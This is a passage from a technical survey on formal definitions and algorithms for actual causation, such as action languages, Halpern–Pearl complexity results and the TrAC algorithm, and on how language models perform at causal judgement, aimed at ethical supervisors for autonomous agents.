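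Other action languages allow conditional effects directly. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) uses a fragment of the language C+ that has them, along with laws by which one fact makes another true in the same state, but the fragment permits only one action at each step.

Ji's main concern is that ordinary action languages fix their vocabulary and laws in advance, while software agents can gain or lose tools as they run. For example, if an agent has no calculator, its model may have no action for multiplying 23 by 17. In Ji's language, loading a tool is an action that adds the tool's own actions, facts and laws to the model. A modeller could instead include every possible tool in a fixed description and record which are available, but would have to know them all beforehand.

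The missing "prevents" relation matters more for ethics, because a rule about rescues depends on it. Berreby and colleagues wrote rules that express prevention in an event-based program, but nobody has yet extended the soundness and completeness proofs for the NESS program to such a relation.

### Which fault overheated the reactor?

In February 2026, Khan and colleagues studied domains that combine discrete actions with continuous change. In their example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A coolant pipe bursts at second 5, the cooling system fails at second 15, someone measures the radiation at second 20, and someone repairs the pipe at second 26. The temperature rises by 35 degrees a second if only the pipe has burst, by 55 if only the cooling system has failed, and by 100 with both faults. The core therefore reaches 300 degrees at second 15 and 1,000 at second 22.

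To find the primary cause of the temperature being at least 1,000 degrees, their definition takes three steps:

1. Find the period between actions in which the temperature reached this level and after which it stayed there.
2. Find the condition that governed the temperature during this period. Here, both faults were present.
3. Find the action that made this condition true.

The failure of the cooling system made the core hotter. Without that failure, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by second 26. The radiation measurement came later but had no effect on the temperature.

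Continuous change also allows a preempted cause to come before the actual one. Suppose nobody repairs the pipe until second 40. The burst pipe alone would have brought the core to 1,000 degrees at second 35, but the later failure of the cooling system got it there sooner. Khan and colleagues' modified but-for test therefore replaces the failure with an action that does nothing, then does the same to each new primary cause until none remains. They prove that the outcome then no longer occurs or the remaining actions become impossible, provided that no condition that changes the temperature was true at the start. Here the test also replaces the burst, so the repair at second 40 becomes impossible.

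They warn that this theorem does not prove their definition correct, because a definition could satisfy the same property by always picking the last action that had any effect on the world, or even the last action that was not a deliberate "do nothing".

The definition also leaves out contributors that a supervisor would need to know about. The burst pipe passes the but-for test too, because without the burst the core would have been at only 555 degrees at second 26. But the burst is not a primary cause, and Khan and colleagues leave both indirect causes and outcomes that combine several conditions to later work. Their scenarios allow only one action at a time.

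### Defaults, unknown times and circular rules

Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023), in *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, think that the problem of actual causation remains unsolved because researchers have paid too little attention to background knowledge. Their language W, based on ASP, keeps general laws separate from the record of a particular story. In simplified form, one of its laws is:

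```
m(A): broken(I) ← throw(A, I-D), duration(A) = D,
                  ¬broken(I-1), ¬ab(m(A), I)
```

If the rock from throw A arrives after D steps and the bottle is still intact, the bottle breaks unless the law is abnormal (`ab`) at that moment. This last condition makes the law a default, so the modeller can add an exception for a rock too weak to break the bottle without rewriting the law.

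W also has abstract time steps, which stand for unknown times. The modeller can state that Suzy's rock arrived first without deciding when she threw it or how fast it flew:

```
t1 + duration(a1) < t2 + duration(a2)
```

The modeller reverses the inequality to make Billy's rock arrive first. Gelfond and colleagues object that the general laws of most earlier models include the order of arrival, so a small change to the story requires a new model.

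In a recursive definition, facts can depend on each other in a circle. Suppose lake A is polluted if someone dumps waste in it or if lake B is polluted, and lake B is polluted if lake A is. If we treat these rules as equations and nobody dumps waste, they have two solutions, one in which both lakes are clean and one in which each pollutes the other. ASP accepts only the smallest set of conclusions that the rules support, so both lakes are clean. Acyclic structural models don't allow such circles.

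W's definition of cause is based on the moment when deliberate actions made the outcome predictable. It also gives derivations that rely on inertia priority over those that need extra causal laws. When an engineer diverts a train between tracks that rejoin, the program can derive the train's arrival without using the diversion, so the diversion is not a cause. The result stays the same if the modeller adds a neutral position to the switch.

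The results suit ethics less well when someone gives an order. If a stronger girl orders Suzy and Billy to throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, the order to Suzy is the only deliberate cause of the broken bottle. In this model, people obey orders by default unless they deliberately refuse, so Suzy's throw counts only as a triggered event. A supervisor that looked only for deliberate causes would clear anyone who followed orders. In the event models of Berreby and colleagues, the causal chain instead stops at Suzy's decision. Gelfond and colleagues limit their definition to deterministic stories and leave prevention, probability and algorithms for finding causes to later work.

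### Features and formalisms

In the table, "limit" means a proof or the formalism's definition excludes the feature. "Not built" means the published version lacks it, but no known result rules it out. "By hand" means the modeller can add it with extra variables, labels or events. The extended structural models are those of Peters and Halpern for continuous time and Beckers for nondeterminism.

| Feature | Finite acyclic equations | Extended structural models | NESS action language | Hybrid situation calculus | Language W |
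|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in steps | By hand | By hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous time | Limit | Yes | Not built | Yes | Not built |
| Laws that permit several outcomes | Limit | Yes | Not built | Not built; a discrete version exists | Not built |
| Events distinct from facts | By hand | By hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General rules about objects | By hand, one variable per object | By hand, one variable per object | By hand, one fluent per object | Yes | Yes |
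| Simultaneous actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not built | Yes |
| Conditional effects | Yes | Yes | By hand | Yes | Yes |
| Prevention as a separate relation | By hand | By hand | Not built | Not built | Not built |
| Different verdicts for the candle and the alarm clock | Limit, with the equations above | Limit, with the equations above | Not built | Not built | Not built |

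## Computing the causes and supplying the model

The story of Suzy, Billy and the bottle needs five variables, and a person can check every verdict about it by hand. A supervisor for a hospital robot would work with far larger models and would have to reach its verdicts before the robot acts. Someone would also have to write those models.

### The cost of checking one cause

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows, in the worst case, as the input gets larger. Polynomial growth, such as the square of the number of variables, counts as manageable. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even though finding the proof may take much longer. It is in co-NP if the same is true of "no" answers. The hardest problems in a class are called "complete" for it, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete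 problem.

Checking a candidate cause under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition involves both an NP question and a co-NP question. Condition AC2 requires that some alternative value and some choice of held facts would remove the outcome. Checking this is in NP because a program can confirm a given choice by solving the equations once. Condition AC3 requires that every smaller part of the candidate fails AC2. Checking this is in co-NP because a single part that passes is enough to show that AC3 is false. Halpern proves that the whole problem is complete for the class DP. Another problem in DP is deciding whether the largest fully connected group in a network has exactly k members, which requires checking that a group of k exists and that no larger one does.

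The earlier versions are harder to compute in general. Eiter and Lukasiewicz established the computational complexity of the 2001 version, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) later did the same for the 2005 version.

| Version | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete; NP-complete if all variables are true or false | Some choice works against every possible challenge |
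| 2005 | D₂ᵖ-complete | A Σ₂ᵖ question combined with the reverse of one |
| 2015 | DP-complete | An NP question combined with a co-NP question |
| 2015, single event as the candidate | NP-complete | Some choice works |

Halpern's proof shows where the difficulty lies. Take any logical formula φ about the variables X1 to Xn and build this model:

```
X0 = U
X1 = X0, ..., Xn = X0
Y  = X0 and φ
```

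In the setting U = 0, every variable is 0. To show that X0 = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X0 to 1. The other variables then become 1, except those we hold at their actual value of 0. By choosing which to hold, we can give X1 to Xn any combination of values, so X0 = 0 is a cause if and only if some combination makes φ true. Finding such a combination is the best-known NP-complete problem. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion combinations.

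These are worst cases, and programs called SAT solvers often find a suitable combination without trying them all. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses such solvers to check whether a given candidate is a cause under the 2015 definition.

In some restricted models, causes are easy to check even in the worst case. A fault tree, for example, is an engineering diagram that shows how component failures combine through "and" and "or" to make a system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that a program can check a cause in such a tree in polynomial time under the 2015 definition, while checking under the two earlier versions remains NP-complete. This is probably because the equations contain no "not". Preventing one failure can't bring about another, so holding facts fixed never helps to remove the outcome, and AC2 reduces to the but-for test. But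 without "not", a tree can't represent a backup that starts only when the main system stops, or Billy's rock, which hits only if Suzy's does not. Such cases defeat the but-for test, and allowing for them makes the calculation slow.

Judging harm is at least as hard computationally as finding causes. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, as is deciding whether it was a cause. To calculate how much harm the action did, a polynomial-time program needs the answers to several NP questions, though their number grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

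### Checking a plan

The time it takes to judge a robot's multi-step plan depends on the ethical principle. Of the principles that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel apply to plans, the ban on intrinsically bad acts is the fastest to check. A program reads through the plan once, so the checking time grows linearly with the plan's length.

The utilitarian principle takes far more computation to check, because it compares the final state with every other reachable one. Twenty true-or-false facts can produce over a million states, and the route to the best one may be very long. Checking the principle is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and co-NP.

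The do-no-harm principle falls between the two. Checking it means considering every set of actions the agent could have left out, not only the whole plan, because one action in a plan can undo the good done by another. Suppose a robot dries a wet floor and then spills water on it. If the robot had done nothing, the floor would still be wet, but if it had left out only the spill, the floor would be dry. To show that a plan violates the principle, a program needs only a list of actions to leave out and one simulation without them. The problem is therefore in co-NP, although finding the right list may mean searching through all the sets.

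Lindner and colleagues also define an Asimovian principle, which forbids a plan if any other plan would have avoided one of its harms. To check a plan against this principle, a program has to search through the alternatives. The principle may forbid every plan. In both trolley problems, someone dies whatever the agent does, and another plan would have saved that person, so the principle forbids both acting and refraining.

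*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) surveys results of this kind and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This conclusion is reasonable for a machine that must always give the best answer, in any situation, in time, but it doesn't rule out a supervisor that applies one computationally tractable principle in a small domain, for example by checking each action in a plan against a list of prohibitions.

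### Every scenario or just one

In the event model of Berreby and colleagues, one rule produces all the scenarios that an agent could bring about. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
0 { performs(A,T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T).
```

At each time, the agent performs at most one action, and every answer set is a separate scenario. A constraint removes scenarios in which an agent performs an action whose preconditions do not hold.

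If the agent faces n yes-or-no choices, and no choice affects whether the others are available, the rule generates 2ⁿ scenarios. Ten choices give 1,024 scenarios and twenty give 1,048,576. Choices that depend on each other give fewer. Paul's four possible actions at the car wreck produce only five scenarios, whereas four independent choices would produce 16.

The tests for cruciality and for the two kinds of necessity need all these scenarios, whereas counterfactual validity needs only one alternative.

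Tracing causes within a single scenario takes much less computation. The NESS program of Sarmiento and colleagues follows links between events that occurred and facts that held, and it provably finds every cause that satisfies their definition. With 10 possible events and 10 fluents over 20 time steps, there are at most 200 occurrences of events and about 200 true facts, so roughly 40,000 pairs to consider. Doubling the time steps would quadruple the number of pairs, whereas adding twenty independent choices would multiply the number of scenarios by about a million.

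The saving depends on how the modeller writes the conditions. The NESS definition requires each condition to be a list of alternatives joined by "or". Suppose a machine runs only if each of its n parts has power from either the mains or a battery. The list then has 2ⁿ alternatives, one for each combination of power sources. The modeller can avoid the long list by adding a fluent for whether each part has power, but new fluents can change which events count as causes, as the closed path in the shock circuit did.

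An agent also can't decide what to do from a single trace. It needs at least two simulations to choose between two actions, and if it is choosing a plan of twenty steps, it faces the million scenarios again. Berreby and colleagues let the modeller ban certain events, and the solver discards every scenario that contains one. This leaves fewer scenarios to judge, though the solver may still have to search for the ones that remain.

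### Listing every cause

To assign responsibility for an outcome, a supervisor may need all of its causes, not just a verdict on one suspect. The algorithm by Woydt and colleagues, called TrAC ("Tracing Actual Causes"), produces this list under the 2015 definition. It works backwards from the absence of the outcome. In the bottle story, where both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, the steps are:

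1. Find every combination of values in which the outcome is absent. Since BS = SH or BH, an unbroken bottle requires both SH and BH to be 0. TrAC continues in this way through the earlier equations.
2. Generate sets of variables for interventions. Starting from the outcome, the program keeps each variable or replaces it with the variables in its equation, then takes any non-empty part of the result. BS gives SH and BH. If the program then replaces SH and keeps BH, it gets ST and BH.
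3. For each set, ignore the equations of its members and recalculate the combinations from step 1. Then divide the set in every possible way into a candidate cause and facts to hold fixed. The candidate passes if one of the combinations fits the actual setting and gives the held facts their actual values.
4. Remove every candidate that contains a smaller one that passed.

The set of ST and BH can be divided so that ST is the candidate and BH is held at 0. The combination in which ST, SH, BH and BS are all 0 fits, so Suzy's throw passes. If BH is the candidate and ST stays at 1, Suzy's rock hits and no combination fits. The pair of throws also passes, but step 4 removes it because it contains Suzy's throw. The two remaining causes are Suzy's throw and her hit.

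In step 3, the program looks up an answer in a set it has already calculated instead of trying the candidate's alternative values one by one, so variables with many possible values do not increase the number of look-ups. Woydt and colleagues prove that TrAC returns every actual cause and nothing else in any acyclic model, and they describe this as the first such guarantee. Earlier exact methods returned one smallest cause, and a method that also covered models with more than two values per variable had no guarantee.

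In the worst case, the number of look-ups still grows as 3ᵃ, where a is the number of variables that influence the outcome, because each variable can be in the candidate, among the held facts, or in neither. With 14 such variables, that is nearly 4.8 million look-ups. TrAC avoids many of them by starting with the smallest sets, skipping candidates that contain a known cause, and skipping a whole set if no values of its members could remove the outcome.

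Woydt and colleagues tested TrAC on 390 random models with 3 to 15 true-or-false variables. Each equation joined its inputs with "and" or "or", after negating some of them at random. In models with at least ten variables and a link between at least half of the possible pairs, the short cuts removed over 97% of the sets on average. At 15 variables, the mean running time depended heavily on the number of links:

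| Share of possible links present | Mean time at 15 variables |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 seconds |
| 50% | 18 seconds |
| 75% | 773 seconds |

The slowest run took about 27 minutes. Programs that look for a single cause were faster, as one would expect from an easier task.

Memory sets a stricter limit than time. On a machine with 32 gigabytes, all runs with up to 15 variables finished, but those with 16 ran out of memory. Each extra true-or-false variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory makes room for about one more variable. An ethical domain reaches this limit quickly if the modeller gives each fact a separate variable for each time point, since five facts over three time points make 15 variables. Woydt and colleagues also offer a compact approximation, which can safely rule out candidates but cannot confirm them.

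Some outcomes have too many causes for even a perfect algorithm to list. When eleven voters elect a candidate unanimously, every group of six votes is a cause, so there are 462 causes. With 101 voters there are about 2 × 10²⁹. To find one voter's degree of responsibility, a supervisor should look for the smallest cause that includes that voter's vote instead of listing them all.

### The clock and the variables

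TrAC requires a fully specified model, and its guarantee covers only the step from the model to the verdict. Suppose one company spills solvent into a village well at 9 a.m. and another does so at 10 a.m. Each spill is enough to make the water undrinkable. In the action language of Sarmiento and colleagues, the modeller has to choose how much time passes in one step:

| Clock | Times of the spills | What happens in the model | Causes under the NESS definition (derived) |
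|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 0 and 1 | The water is undrinkable from time 1, so the second spill has no actual effect | Only the first spill |
| Daily | Both at 0 | Both spills make the water undrinkable at time 1 | Both spills |

The companies did the same things in both rows. The second company would prefer the hourly clock, and the first would prefer the coarser one because it makes them share the blame. The spills did happen in a particular order, which favours the finer clock, but a finer clock also makes the calculation larger. An agent with one yes-or-no choice a day has two scenarios for that day, while an agent with an independent yes-or-no choice every hour has nearly 17 million.

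If the model has variables only for the spills and the state of the water, Halpern's 2015 definition implies, with either clock, that the two spills together are the cause of the water being undrinkable at the end. But if the modeller using the hourly clock adds a variable for whether the second spill changed the water, the first spill becomes a cause by itself, like the useful press in the light-switch equations.

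Adding a harmless detail to the mechanism can also change a verdict. Halpern illustrates this problem with a definition by Ned Hall, which he calls the H-account. It allows us to change other variables while we test a cause, provided that every variable on the path from the cause to the outcome keeps its actual value. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and it passes:

```
Without a machine:   passes := vote_1 or vote_2

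With a machine:      count  := vote_1 + vote_2
                     passes := count ≥ 1
```

In the model without the machine, we may suppose that the second person voted against. The measure still passes, but it now depends on the first vote, so the first vote is a cause. In the model with the machine, supposing this lowers the count from 2 to 1. We may not suppose this, because the count is on the path from the first vote to the result, so neither vote is a cause any more. The votes and the rule for passing the measure are the same in both models. The 2015 definition passes this test because it treats the two votes together as a cause in both models, but it gave different answers about the train on the rejoining tracks when the modeller changed the variables.

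As a precaution, the supervisor can run several reasonable models of the same events and act only on verdicts that all of them support. When the models disagree, as they do about the two spills, the supervisor can show a person which assumption caused the disagreement.

### Language models as judges and modellers

The equations cannot be worked out from data alone, as the example of the mild and strong drugs showed. People can write causal models by hand, but that takes time and expertise, so one might ask a language model either to judge causation directly or to write the causal model.

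*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tests the first option with HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 short stories, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether one event caused another. The correct answers come from the majority view in earlier psychology experiments. Zhang and colleagues annotated 133 of the stories by hand, wrote 30 new questions about them, and had GPT-4o rewrite the stories in new settings to produce the other 930.

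They also built a procedure called HCR-Reasoner. A language model lists the events in a story, their order and whether they occurred. It then judges whether each one is an actual cause under the 2015 definition, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. Fixed rules turn these judgements into an answer, with some help from the language model in comparing degrees of responsibility. The accuracies for six of the nine models were:

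| Language model | Direct answer | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Answering "yes" every time would score 53.8%, so the direct answers were poor. Asking the models to think step by step did not reliably help. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%, partly because every story has a single correct answer, even one that split participants 51 to 49. The language models date from 2023 to early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores do not show what current models can do.

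The gains from HCR-Reasoner should also be discounted, because Zhang and colleagues used its fixed rules to check the rewritten stories, and every story passed. The rules therefore give the correct answer to these stories whenever their input judgements are right, which favours HCR-Reasoner over any other procedure. But it also helped on the original stories, where it raised GPT-4's score from 66.8% to 75.5%.

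The language models identified about 95% of the candidate causes in the story correctly, and most of their errors came later, when they judged what role each event had played. Most models did worse when they only listed the events before answering than when they answered directly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 63.7% to 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had included irrelevant events. GPT-4 had the highest score, but its answers depended mainly on whether an event was necessary and too little on whether it was an actual cause, so it may have used a shortcut close to the but-for test.

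A high score on the benchmark would not make a language model a suitable causal module for an ethical supervisor. In one story, Janet is responsible for oiling a factory's machines and forgets. Kate, who works in human resources and has no such duty, notices but does nothing, and a machine breaks down. The benchmark's answer is that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. The fixed rules give the same answer because the omission was an actual cause and Kate acted knowingly. Her state of mind therefore affects what she is judged to have caused, whereas Wright would consider it in a separate inquiry into wrongful conduct.

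Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, studied general causal reasoning instead. They gave four language models and human participants problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, and asked how likely one event was, given the others. When the effect had occurred, GPT-4o and Claude correctly lowered their estimate of one cause after learning that the other was present, but Gemini-Pro and GPT-3.5 did not. All four models, like the people, treated the causes as less independent than the problem stated. A language model with this bias might add a link between two unrelated factories.

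HCR-Reasoner uses the list of events that occurred in place of equations and relies on the language model to infer what would have happened otherwise. Zhang and colleagues concede that language models alone are not enough to identify actual causes, and they call for a more formal component. A language model could instead write the equations or the domain description, and TrAC or an ASP solver could derive the causes. The solver would apply the definition without error, but it would not detect a false equation. Superfluous events would greatly increase the memory TrAC needs, which doubles with each additional true-or-false variable. The advantage is that an engineer could read the line about the treatment plant and see that it was wrong, which is not possible when a language model answers only "yes".
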